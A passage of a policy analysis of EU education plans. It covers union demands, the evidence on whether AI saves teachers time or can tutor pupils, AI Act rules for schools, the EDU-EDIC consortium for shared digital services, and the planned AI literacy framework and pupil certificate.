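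The unions took the same demands to a Council of Europe conference of education ministers in Podgorica on 3 December. The Council of Europe has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. ETUCE's delegation included national unions from Ireland, Germany, France and Poland. According to ETUCE (2026), its members discussed fair remuneration, career development and growing pressure on teachers over the grades they give. Ministers adopted a resolution on empowering educators, which drew on a White Paper by ETUCE, the Council of Europe and the UCL Institute of Education. The unions can now cite two European texts in national negotiations with the governments and employers that will decide teachers' pay.

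## Whether AI can ease teacher shortages

The Commission's answers to teacher shortages include teachers' agency in the use of AI, which Xinhua described as agency "in deciding how AI is used". This concerns who controls the technology and is not a promise that AI will make up for missing teachers. When the Commission outlined the package in July, it mentioned AI under digital infrastructure, not in its plans for the teaching profession.

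At the launch, Mînzatu presented AI mainly as a help to pupils. Reporters asked about AI in schools at a time when the EU was also trying to keep young teenagers off social media, and she replied that the two policies did not conflict. According to Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026), she said that AI could help by "really amplifying certain educational processes", and named tutoring and personalised learning. Her remark has some bearing on staffing, since people would otherwise have to do the tutoring, but she did not offer AI as a way to fill vacancies.

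The Commission came closer to that six weeks earlier in *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report from its education department on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The report lists "administrative-burden-relief to overworked teachers" among the technology's advantages, along with personalised tutoring and support for pupils with special needs.

AI could reduce shortages by saving teachers time, making the job attractive enough that more of them stay, or doing some of the teaching. There is reasonably good evidence that AI saves teachers some time, weak evidence on whether it keeps them in the job, and mixed evidence on whether it can teach.

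### Time saved on planning and marking

In TALIS 2024, 36% of lower secondary teachers across the OECD had used AI in their work in the past year. The share was 14% in France and 75% in Singapore. Most users asked it to summarise a topic or plan a lesson, and only about a quarter used it to assess pupils' work. These figures are two years old and are probably higher now.

The best evidence on planning comes from England. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (Palak Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. Half of the teachers received a guide to using ChatGPT and planned lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds with it, while the others planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the other group's 82 minutes. A panel that did not know which teachers had used ChatGPT saw no difference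 in the quality of their materials.

The 31% cut came to only 25 minutes a week because the trial covered just some of each teacher's classes. Teachers might save more if they used AI for all their planning, or less if they already had good lessons from previous years.

Surveys give much higher figures. In *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,232 American state school teachers, those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. The survey covered far more tasks than the English trial, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Enthusiasts are also more likely to become weekly users, and people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without help.

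Danish data suggest that even if AI saves time, it may not shorten the working week. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, to official data on pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, yet their recorded hours did not change. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker, so the savings may have grown since, but it is less clear that better tools would change how employers and workers use the time saved.

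Fewer trials have tested AI for marking than for lesson planning. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), Owen Henkel and colleagues had GPT-4 mark short science and history answers by British pupils. Its marks matched those of expert markers almost as closely as the experts' marks matched one another. But short answers are easier to mark than longer work, and a teacher who has to check every mark will save little time.

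A much larger experiment in Brazil tested an older kind of AI. Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, randomly assigned 178 secondary schools to use software that marked practice essays, to use the same software with extra human markers, or to carry on as before. Both versions raised scores on the national exam essay by about 0.09 SD, so the human markers added nothing measurable. Pupils wrote more essays and discussed more of them individually with their teachers. Teachers seem to have spent the time they saved on helping their existing pupils. This benefited the pupils, but it did not reduce teachers' workload or fill vacant posts.

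### Where the saved hours go

According to the Commission, teachers in the EU spend half their working time teaching, a quarter on preparation and marking, and a quarter on other duties, such as meetings, administration and contact with parents. In a 40-hour week, preparation and marking would therefore take 10 hours. If AI cut that by 30%, roughly the saving on planning in the English trial, each teacher would gain three hours a week.

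A school short of staff might want to use those hours for more lessons, but each new lesson needs its own preparation. An hour of teaching used to require 30 minutes of preparation and marking and now requires 21. If teaching takes up a share *T* of the week and other duties still take 25%, then

*T* + 0.35*T* + 25 = 100, so *T* = 75 / 1.35 ≈ 55.6.

| Use of the saved time | Teaching | Preparation and marking | Other duties | Time off |
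|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| All to rest | 50% | 17.5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Half to rest, half to new classes | 52.8% | 18.5% | 25% | 3.8% |
| All to new classes | 55.6% | 19.4% | 25% | 0% |

If teachers spend all three hours saved each week on new classes, each gives 11% more lessons, and nine teachers can do the work of ten. In theory, that would cover the whole shortage in Dutch primary schools, which was just under 10% of posts in 2023. But teachers would work as long as before and teach more classes. If they use the time to rest instead, the school covers no extra lessons, so a minister cannot count the same hours towards both filling vacancies and reducing workload.

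Even the 11% is optimistic, partly because more classes usually mean more parents to meet and more reports to write. If other duties grow in line with lessons, teaching rises only to 54.1% of the week. If AI speeds up planning but not marking, and planning makes up 60% of their combined time, teaching rises to 53.2%.

The hours saved would also have to be in the schools and subjects with shortages. Time that AI saves a history teacher in Lyon does not help a village school that lacks a physics teacher. Many countries also fix the number of lessons teachers give by law or collective agreement. Most French secondary teachers, for example, must teach 18 hours a week, and the government would have to change that rule or pay overtime to get more. When the German state of Saxony-Anhalt required its teachers to give an extra lesson a week in 2023, the teachers' union GEW fought the decision. A government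 that introduced AI to relieve teachers and then raised their teaching hours could expect similar opposition.

### Whether AI makes teaching more attractive

If governments let teachers keep the three hours saved, a teacher on a 40-hour week would work 37 hours for the same salary, which is about 8% more per hour. Payments of about that size made young mathematics and physics teachers in England less likely to leave. A teacher with rent to pay may prefer money to free time, but the comparison suggests that saving this much time could help retain teachers.

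Any time AI tools save teachers would come mostly from marking and lesson planning. In *When is high workload bad for teacher wellbeing?*, John Jerrim and Sam Sims (2021) compared teachers' tasks using an earlier round of TALIS and found that long hours of these two were especially closely linked to stress.

Deepak Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2025) studied 1,043 teachers in government schools in Karnataka, India, who used an AI lesson planner. The teachers used it to save time and to produce the paperwork the authorities required, and they found planning less stressful. But staff shortages and too much administration still limited how far they could change their teaching. The study had no randomised comparison group and did not show whether fewer teachers resigned.

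AI also creates work for teachers. In TALIS 2024, about seven in ten teachers thought that AI lets pupils pass off others' work as their own. Teachers have to investigate suspicious essays or design homework that a chatbot cannot do in seconds. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new tasks even for some workers who did not use them, such as teachers who check homework for AI use.

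The Commission's emphasis on agency makes most sense here. ETUCE notes that the Commission's analysis of TALIS 2024 stressed professional autonomy as a reason people find teaching attractive. A planning tool that teachers choose and can ignore adds to that autonomy, while a ministry that requires everyone to teach from AI-generated lessons takes it away, even if this saves as much time. In May 2026, EU ministers urged governments not to let AI undermine teachers' autonomy or sustainable working conditions, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems*.

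So far, trials of AI tools have measured time and quality rather than teacher resignations. Governments should also be wary of crediting AI with any recent improvement. In PISA 2025, head teachers across the OECD reported smaller teacher shortages than in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, but the end of teachers' pandemic absences is a much simpler explanation.

### AI tutors

If AI could do part of the teaching well, schools might need fewer teachers for the same lessons. Human tutoring works well but is expensive, so even a moderately good AI tutor would be valuable.

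Most of the encouraging trials kept a person in charge. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues studied 900 online tutors and 1,800 pupils from disadvantaged American communities. Half of the tutors had an AI assistant that suggested what to write next, such as a hint or a question. Their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a session's topic, and the gain was nine points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor a year. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concludes from such research that AI tools made for education can help inexperienced tutors teach better. This could make tutoring easier to expand, since a ministry could recruit students or retired people instead of competing with schools for qualified teachers.

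In a 2025 British trial, the AI wrote the messages itself. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Human tutors read each message before it went out and approved about three quarters with little or no change. Pupils with the AI tutor solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had a human tutor alone. The sample was small, and the tutors who checked the messages were experts. If every AI tutor needs an expert to read its messages, the saving in staff depends on how many conversations one expert can follow at once.

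Results from outside Europe look impressive but are hard to apply to staffing. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (Martín De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used a chatbot in after-school sessions for six weeks, guided by teachers. Their scores rose by about 0.3 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the gain includes the effect of more teaching time. The programme also used more teacher hours than ordinary school.

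*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students alternated between a custom-built AI tutor at home and a well-taught class. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time. This is one of the few trials in which AI replaced a lesson rather than adding to one. But these students chose to study physics and had spent years learning how to study, whereas a 13-year-old who is failing mathematics may give up on the tutor.

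*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), shows what can go wrong at school age. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. After a teacher had reviewed the topic, the pupils practised in one of three ways and then sat an exam without any help:

- Some had only their books and notes, as usual.
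- Some had a standard chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They scored 48% higher in practice than pupils with only books, but 17% lower in the exam.
- Some had the same model with teachers' hints and instructions not to give the answer away. They scored 127% higher in practice, and about the same as pupils with only books in the exam.

Pupils with the standard chatbot often just asked for the answer and did not realise that they had learned less. The version with safeguards prevented nearly all of this harm but produced no lasting gain, which is disappointing for anyone hoping that AI can take over some of the teaching.

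GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems in that trial, but current models would solve almost all of them. That should make a good AI tutor more reliable, but it also gives pupils more reason to copy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD found similar results in studies from Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands, so the pattern does not seem limited to one Turkish school.

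### How pupils already use AI

PISA 2025 was the first round to ask 15-year-olds about AI chatbots. The OECD reports that 46% of students across its member countries use them at least weekly to help them learn. The Star reported in *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) that only 14% never or almost never use AI for schoolwork. Most pupils will therefore have AI whatever their school decides, although some schools are limiting it in class. New York City has banned AI tools in its elementary and middle schools for this school year.

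The link between AI use and test scores depends on what pupils use AI for. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA results, reports that in most countries pupils who use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks do worse in science than those who don't. Pupils who use AI weekly for general help with learning score about the same as non-users. Pupils who often use AI to learn, and whose schools teach them to judge the quality of its answers, score slightly higher than those who use it rarely or never.

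These findings fit the Turkish trial, in which the pupils who could get answers on demand lost the most. The Commission's *Friend or foe?* describes experiments in which pupils learned more when they engaged with AI constructively and less when they copied it mechanically, and says that PISA 2025 has "confirmed" this result. "Confirmed" is too strong, because a survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether AI lowered a pupil's score or whether a pupil who was already struggling turned to AI for help. The experiments are better evidence, and the PISA pattern across millions of pupils is only consistent with them.

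The last of the PISA findings matters most for teacher shortages. Pupils seem to benefit from AI when someone, usually a teacher, teaches them to question it. If AI helps pupils only with more guidance, its use in schools may increase the demand for teachers' time.

### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, sorts them by risk. It treats four uses in education as high-risk:

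- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including to steer what they study next
- judging what level of education a pupil should receive
- watching for cheating in tests

Tools that draft lesson plans are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so the best-tested way to save teachers' time faces few legal obstacles. Software that marks essays is generally high-risk, and so is an AI tutor that uses its assessment of a pupil to choose the next exercise, which is much of what people mean by personalised learning. Systems that sift job applications or evaluate staff are also high-risk under the Act's employment rules, which a ministry would have to follow if it used AI to speed up teacher recruitment.

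Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, manage their risks and design them so that a person can oversee them. Schools must assign trained staff to oversee these systems and tell the people affected that they are in use. Systems that only perform narrow supporting tasks are exempt, which might cover a program that corrects the spelling in a teacher's comments, but a system that profiles pupils is never exempt. A school that makes an ordinary chatbot its regular grading tool may take on a supplier's duties itself.

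Oversight uses some of the time that AI saves. Teachers have to read some essays themselves to oversee the software's marking, but they save almost no time if they reread every essay before accepting its mark. Schools could preserve part of the saving by checking a sample and all the borderline cases.

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to infer the emotions of pupils or staff in schools from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out cameras that identify bored-looking pupils for the teacher. The ban does not cover software that infers frustration from a pupil's written answers, because written text is not biometric data.

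The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, so schools will buy and use marking software for another year without this protection. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. ETUCE's *Stop the Rollback* (2025) called the proposals "a major rollback of essential protections". The Commission argued that the technical standards suppliers need in order to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason for some delay, but pupils and teachers bear the risk in the meantime.

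National laws on supervision, qualifications and class size require a human teacher in the classroom, and national governments could change them. The Act contains no such requirement.

### Deskilling, unequal access and replacement

Teachers might lose skills, or never acquire them, if AI does their planning. A new teacher who works out how to explain fractions also learns where pupils get confused, and a teacher who uses an AI-generated lesson skips that step. The English trial cannot settle this, because it lasted only part of a school year.

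Routine use of AI may weaken teachers' own skills, as it may have done for doctors in Poland. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after these doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of their procedures without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Unlike these doctors, teachers can also read and rewrite what the AI produces at their own pace. A sensible precaution would be for trainees to plan most lessons themselves and for experienced teachers to use AI freely. The drawback is that novices would save the most time with AI, because they have no stock of old lessons, and they are at high risk of leaving teaching.

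PISA data already show unequal access. Advantaged pupils more often say that their school teaches them to assess AI-generated information, and their head teachers more often say that the school is ready for digital learning. *Early adopters show how GenAI is reshaping secondary education* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, found that AI had entered classrooms faster than guidance had. Free public tools would help, and eight governments have founded a consortium to build shared AI services for schools. But pupils also need to be taught to question fluent AI answers, and the schools with the most disadvantaged pupils often have the fewest experienced teachers.

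Governments could also use AI to replace teachers. In their May conclusions, ministers said that teachers must stay at the centre of learning, according to EPR, but these conclusions are not binding. Schools in most of the EU cannot fill their existing posts, so mass dismissals are unlikely in the near future. It is more plausible that governments would replace teachers gradually, by leaving posts empty because pupils have software or by raising class sizes because marking has become quicker. This would probably happen first in places that struggle to recruit, and children there would get software instead of the teacher that children elsewhere still had.

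Replacing teachers with AI has not saved much labour at one school that tried it. David Game College, a private school in London, began a "teacherless" course for about 20 pupils in 2024. AI software taught the academic subjects, and the school employed three learning coaches to support the pupils. The course had about one adult for every seven pupils, which is far more adults per pupil than in an ordinary class.

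Still, for a school with a vacancy, the fair comparison is sometimes between AI and what pupils would get without it. If nobody has applied to teach physics, they may get a biology teacher working outside their subject, or no physics at all. An AI tutor with an adult in the room might do better than either. The European Commission could test this by paying for a trial in schools that have advertised a physics post without success. Half of the schools, chosen by lottery, would add an AI tutor to whatever cover they could arrange. Pupils in all the schools would sit the same exam at the end of the year, without AI. If the tutor worked, the schools should keep advertising the post, and the trial could record whether they did.

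## The consortium for shared digital and AI services

Eight EU governments want to make schools less dependent on non-EU technology by developing shared services through the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium on Education (EDU-EDIC). The Commission created the consortium by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2413 of 3 November 2026 and published the decision the next day, according to InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026). The consortium officially launched on 20 November. Its members are Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, and its seat is in The Hague.

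### Why schools depend on foreign suppliers

The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, describes how schools become dependent on large technology companies, a problem known as vendor lock-in. The companies sell schools a package in which login, email, storage and lessons all work together, which teachers find convenient. European alternatives exist for many of the parts, but they don't fit together as well, and a school that switches has to pay for the move and retrain its staff. Buying European software may not end the dependence either, because many smaller suppliers run their products on the same companies' servers.

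Most figures on the scale of this dependence cover the whole economy. Over 80% of the digital infrastructure used in Europe depends on foreign suppliers, according to government figures in Solutions Magazine's *Luxembourg joins France, Germany, the Netherlands, and Italy in a consortium*. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put European providers' share of the European cloud market at about 15% in 2024, down from 29% in 2017. A Danish case gives some idea of the scale in schools. In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority ordered 53 of the country's 98 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for the company's own purposes.

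Keeping the data on servers in Europe only partly solves the problem, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French public data would never be handed over in this way. The Dutch government also worries that a foreign power could use the dependence as leverage in a political dispute.

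European suppliers are mostly small firms and have to adapt their products to each country's login systems and data formats. SURF's *Interoperability is key* (2023) lists three parallel technical specifications for higher education admissions alone.

### How the legal form works

The Digital Decade Policy Programme, a 2022 EU decision that set digital targets for 2030, created European Digital Infrastructure Consortia, or EDICs. At least three member states apply together, the Commission approves the application, and the founders set the rules in the consortium's statutes, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*. An EDIC is a legal person. The Commission gave an earlier one, for open-source software, the power to own property, including intellectual property, to sign contracts and to go to court in every member state. An informal network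 of ministries could not sign a contract with a cloud company or own the software it had paid for.

Under the 2022 decision, an assembly of members controls the budget and appoints a director. Countries can vote if they contribute money or help in kind, such as staff or software, and the statutes determine how much each vote counts. Others may join as observers without a vote. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that centrally managed EU programmes help to fund. ETUCE's request for teachers to help govern EDU-EDIC is hard to meet in full because, unless the members admit other organisations, only governments vote and teachers could at most advise them.

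EDIC status brings no funding, so a consortium depends on its members' contributions and any EU grants it can win. Members' liability is normally limited to their agreed contributions, which makes joining less risky for a small country.

### What a school would get

The European Commission's *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education* lists four lines of work: infrastructure, data, AI and support for education technology firms. It describes them in general terms and names no products. Dutch plans are the best guide to what might follow, because the Netherlands intends to lead the consortium and use it to expand national projects.

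The first line of work covers common technical standards and secure infrastructure. For schools, the most useful early result would probably be a login that does not belong to Google or Microsoft. The Dutch government puts logins first because they control access to everything else. Dutch schools already have a public system, run by the agency Kennisnet, that lets pupils open many suppliers' materials with one account. A shared European version could let a class in Ghent open a Spanish publisher's science program without creating 25 new accounts. The second Dutch priority is cloud storage under European law. Some schools have already moved to a European cloud, including the French secondary schools that *Kijk eens naar deze Franse middelbare scholen* (Hoeffnagel, 2026) presents as an example.

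For AI, the Dutch example is EduGenAI, a chat service for universities and vocational colleges. It runs on a shared hub with several AI models, so the institutions can switch models without changing the service. The institutions recently added €5 million of their own money, and the aim is for all of them to have access by the end of 2026. Kennisnet has been studying a similar service for schools. There is demand for one, since speakers at a parliamentary round table in April called for public control over AI in schools, according to a government letter in 1848.nl's *Publieke AI-voorziening funderend onderwijs* (2026). Teachers could plan lessons with such a tool, and pupils could practise with it, without each opening an account with an American company. If the tool also marked work, the consortium could handle the AI Act's requirements once, on behalf of all its members.

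Schools would benefit only indirectly from the support for education technology firms. A small Slovenian company with a good mathematics program could build it to one standard and sell it in eight countries, which would give schools more choice. But European ownership does not guarantee a competitive market. The Dutch competition authority has been studying the market for digital learning materials in secondary schools, and Tielen (2026) answers parliamentary questions about the study in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Beckerman over het Marktonderzoek Digitale Leermaterialen*. The large publishers in that market are European, and a school can be locked in to them too.

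### A pupil's record crosses a border

The work on data could help, for example, a 13-year-old who moves from Zagreb to Utrecht. At present, her parents would typically bring paper reports and a translation, and the new school would test what she knows. Croatian schools already keep marks in a national electronic gradebook. With common European rules, her parents could ask the old school to release her record, and the gradebook would produce a digitally signed file in an agreed format.

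The school in Utrecht would then check that the file came from a real Croatian school and that nobody had altered it. In October 2026 ten countries launched EBSI, a shared system for checking that digital documents are genuine (Computable's *Tien Europese landen lanceren gedeelde digitale infrastructuur EBSI* (2026)). Croatia and four other members of EDU-EDIC belong to the consortium that runs it, but the Netherlands did not as of May. Alternatively, the girl could carry the record herself in a digital wallet, like the one Dutch universities and colleges are developing for their students' results.

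Next, the Dutch software has to interpret the file. A 5 is the top mark in Croatia, where marks run from 1 to 5, but a fail in the Netherlands, where they run from 1 to 10. A system that copied the number across would record a top pupil as failing, so the standard has to include the scale along with the mark. Dutch schools also divide pupils into academic and vocational tracks from about the age of 12, while Croatian pupils of 13 are still in a common school. Even a perfect file wouldn't show which track she belongs in, so teachers would have to make that difficult decision themselves.

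When a pupil changes schools, the schools also have to decide what information not to share. Her new teachers should probably know that she is dyslexic, but they may have no good reason to know about an old suspension. EU data protection law allows schools to share only what is necessary, and a common framework would have to define what is necessary for a transfer.

Few pupils move abroad in any one year, so the standard would probably be more useful within countries. If a school in Utrecht can export complete records in a common format, it can change software suppliers without losing those records. That would weaken lock-in, including to Dutch companies.

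### Money and timing

The European Commission's press release, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*, gives neither a budget nor a date for the first service. For comparison, an alliance of governments that supports start-ups and plans to become an EDIC received €8.5 million for its first four years, according to the Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026). EDU-EDIC's eight members have more than 25 million school pupils, so the same amount would be less than ten cents per pupil a year.

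That funding could pay to draft standards and negotiate contracts, but not to run an AI service. Even at €1 per pupil a month over a ten-month school year, the service would cost more than €250 million a year. National education budgets would have to cover most of that.

The governments founded EDU-EDIC quickly. The Dutch education ministry held exploratory talks with the Commission in March, April and May 2026, and the decision came in November. In March 2023, by contrast, national representatives chose an EDIC to run a European genome database, and three years later the countries involved were still preparing their application. The Commission's progress report, which covers developments up to May 2026, does not mention an education consortium, even among those at an early stage.

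Starting work may take longer. The table shows how long four earlier consortia needed. It draws on the Commission's report and, for Digital Commons, on Open Future's *Digital Commons EDIC announces leadership and initial projects* (2026).

| Consortium | Commission decision | First milestone | Time taken | Members in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Commons (open-source software) | October 2025 | Director and first projects announced, March 2026 | 5 months | 5 |
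| Language technologies | February 2024 | Fully operational, January 2025 | 11 months | 17 |
| EUROPEUM (runs EBSI) | May 2024 | Director in post, October 2025 | 17 months | 11 |
| CitiVERSE (digital models of cities) | February 2024 | Director appointed, November 2025 | 21 months | 15 |

At those speeds, EDU-EDIC would reach a similar point between April 2027 and August 2028. EUROPEUM took over a working system from the Commission and still needed more than two years from the decision to the October 2026 launch. Schools are unlikely to get new shared services from EDU-EDIC before 2028.

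Joint bargaining could help them sooner. BRF's *Technologie im Bildungswesen* reports that the members hope for savings and a stronger position in public tenders. The Netherlands has shown that this can work. SIVON, a cooperative of school boards, buys technology and negotiates data agreements for them, according to *Building a future proof edtech ecosystem* (2026). In 2021 SIVON and SURF, its counterpart in higher education, found serious privacy risks in Google's education software, and Google agreed to change its terms and products. Eight countries negotiating together would have more influence than the Dutch had alone.

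### The case against

Nineteen member states have not joined the consortium, including Germany, Italy and Poland, as well as Romania and Bulgaria, where results are among the weakest. The eight members have under two fifths of the EU's population. They say other countries can join later, and earlier consortia did grow, CitiVERSE from 11 founding members to 15 and EUROPEUM from nine to 11. The Commission says the services should suit national systems whatever their resources, but it describes them as being for participating countries. Publishing the software as open source would let schools elsewhere use it without waiting for their governments to join.

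Public school platforms have a mixed record. Stockholm spent over 1 billion kronor (roughly €100 million) on one that was so awkward to use that parents built their own app, and in 2020 the Swedish data protection authority fined the city for security flaws. In France, public platforms failed under the load on the first day of a new round of distance learning in April 2021. But Kennisnet's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports 100% availability for the cloud that runs its services for Dutch schools. Stockholm tried to replace many systems at once, so EDU-EDIC would do well to begin with services that do one job, such as login. Its members intend to let countries use the shared services according to their needs.

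Schools may also decide not to use the shared services. The OECD notes that schools in the Netherlands, rather than the ministry, are primarily responsible for finding digital infrastructure. They will probably keep the systems they know unless the new ones are cheaper or clearly better.

Sharing pupil data more widely creates new risks, since an error or a break-in could affect several countries at once. The members cite data protection as a reason for the project, and current arrangements are not very safe. In December 2024 a hacker stole records of tens of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, an American supplier of school software. The risk of sharing depends largely on how the system is designed. If records stay in each school's own system and move only when a family asks, a thief has to break into many systems. A central European database of pupils would be a much more attractive target,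 and the members should rule one out in writing.

The strongest AI models are American, so a purely European service may be worse than the chatbot on a pupil's phone. This matters little for lesson planning, because ChatGPT saved teachers time in the 2024 trial in England and today's European models are almost certainly better than ChatGPT was then. The gap matters more in mathematics tutoring, where one wrong explanation can mislead a pupil.

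A hub like the Dutch one lets schools choose the best model for each task, including American ones, while limiting the personal data that reaches the supplier. It does more for pupils' privacy than for Europe's independence, because an American company could still withdraw its model or raise the price. The language technologies consortium, to which seven of the eight countries belong as full members, is helping develop open European models that could serve as a fallback. The Dutch education ministry sees reason to act soon because people in the sector say schools and colleges are not yet tied to particular AI suppliers. It also warns that if the public service develops too slowly, institutions will feel forced to sign up with the large companies on their own.

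## AI literacy, the pilot certificate and screen time

Pupils will have to judge when to trust the AI their schools use, whichever company makes it. AI literacy is the knowledge and skills to understand, use and judge AI systems. The Commission plans to set out what pupils should learn about AI at each age, advise schools on how to assess it, and pilot a certificate for 15-year-olds. It also wants to keep children under 13 off social media and limit what older teenagers can do there.

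### The AI Literacy Framework

The plans build on an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools that the Commission and the OECD presented on 18 June 2026. CodeAI, an American non-profit formerly called Code.org, supported the work. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* gives the main reasons for the framework, including that education systems have no shared definition of AI literacy and teach it inconsistently.

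More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft in 2025. Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that the comments showed teachers needed material for their existing lessons rather than another subject. The final version has 19 competences, three fewer than the draft, and many more classroom tasks. The table gives one competence and one task from each of the four domains in the online AILit Framework.

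| Domain | Competence | Classroom task |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces | Groups plan a tourist's visit to their town and check AI restaurant tips against other sources |
| Create with AI | Use AI to get feedback and refine one's own work | Pupils compare an early and a final draft, and mark which changes came from an AI tool and which from their own thinking |
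| Manage AI | Decide whether a task suits AI at all | The teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and defend their choice |
| Shape AI | Design AI systems with attention to the data behind them | The class votes on a pet, compares the result with surveys of the year group and the whole school, and discusses how an AI system's advice would change with the data |

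Pupils don't need an AI tool for the last two tasks, and the teacher supplies the AI's answers for the first. A school with few devices could therefore teach much of this.

The framework shows little sign of promoting the products of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, although all three have been among Code.org's donors. In one task pupils study how chatbots may use streak counts, character names and overly agreeable replies to hold their attention. In others they look at AI's energy use or at whose interests a system serves. Rowe also says pupils should learn that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice.

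Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. When judging AI output, for example, pupils at the basic level compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the advanced level, they check several AI accounts of a historical event against reliable sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. The levels are not tied to age, so a 15-year-old who has never had a lesson on AI may well be at the basic level.

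### From framework to certificate

The Commission now has to turn the levels into learning outcomes for each age, write guidance on assessing them, and pilot the certificate from the 2027/28 school year. For example, one outcome might be that 12-year-olds can check an AI answer against two independent sources. The guidance would explain what counts as a proper check, and the certificate would show that a 15-year-old had completed a harder version of the task.

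The age and the starting year are settled. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that the certificate would go to "successful" pupils, which implies that some will not get one. Under the treaties, countries must be free to stay out. The launch-day reports in The Brussels Times and Naharnet do not specify who will set the test, who will mark it, which countries will join or what the certificate will be worth. The Commission may already have answers, and it will need them soon because the first pilot year begins less than a year after the launch.

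Europe has two models for running such a scheme. A foundation owns the European Computer Driving Licence, which grew out of a Finnish certificate from 1988. The foundation writes the syllabus and lets accredited centres run the tests for a fee. In France, pupils take a public online test of digital skills called Pix near the end of lower secondary school, when most are 14 or 15. Since 2025 the French government has also required some year groups to take a short Pix course on AI. France could probably add a European certificate to Pix cheaply. A country without such a platform would have to build one, borrow one or ask teachers, who are already short of time, to do the marking.

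The hardest of these questions is how much the certificate should count. If no school or employer asks for it, pupils have little reason to work for it. If upper secondary schools use it to choose between applicants, it will favour advantaged pupils, who more often have lessons on judging AI output. The Commission would do better to keep the stakes low during the pilot and first find out whether the test works.

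### The PISA test of media and AI literacy

The OECD is preparing a test of its own, the Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) assessment, for PISA 2029. According to *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the test's design, the framework helps to inform the AI competences that MAIL will assess. MAIL is broader than the framework in one way, because it covers all kinds of media, including those that involve no AI.

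Pupils will spend an hour on tasks and then answer a short survey. In the draft's example, they get instructions through a chat tool, read a news page in a browser and open new tabs to find out more. In another possible task, "flag the AI", they would pick out media that AI has created or altered and explain their choices. Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, explains that MAIL leaves out training data and design decisions because these are harder to measure in a large-scale test. That removes much of the Shape domain, so even good MAIL results would be little evidence that pupils understand how people build AI systems.

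MAIL could supply the certificate with ideas for tasks, but it can't replace it. PISA gives no marks to individual pupils, whereas a certificate needs a reliable result for each one, which is more demanding. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the test has a reliability of 0.8, a respectable figure for a test of about an hour. The typical error in one pupil's score is then

15 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 6.7 points.

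A pupil whose true level is 5 points above the pass mark would still fail nearly one time in four. These errors largely cancel out in a national average, but individual pupils would still be wrongly denied a certificate. A longer test or a second attempt would help.

### Whether anyone can measure AI literacy

In *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, Tomáš Lintner (2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and only three tested performance. Nobody had checked whether any of the 16 worked equally well across cultures, and a certificate for use in many EU countries would need that evidence.

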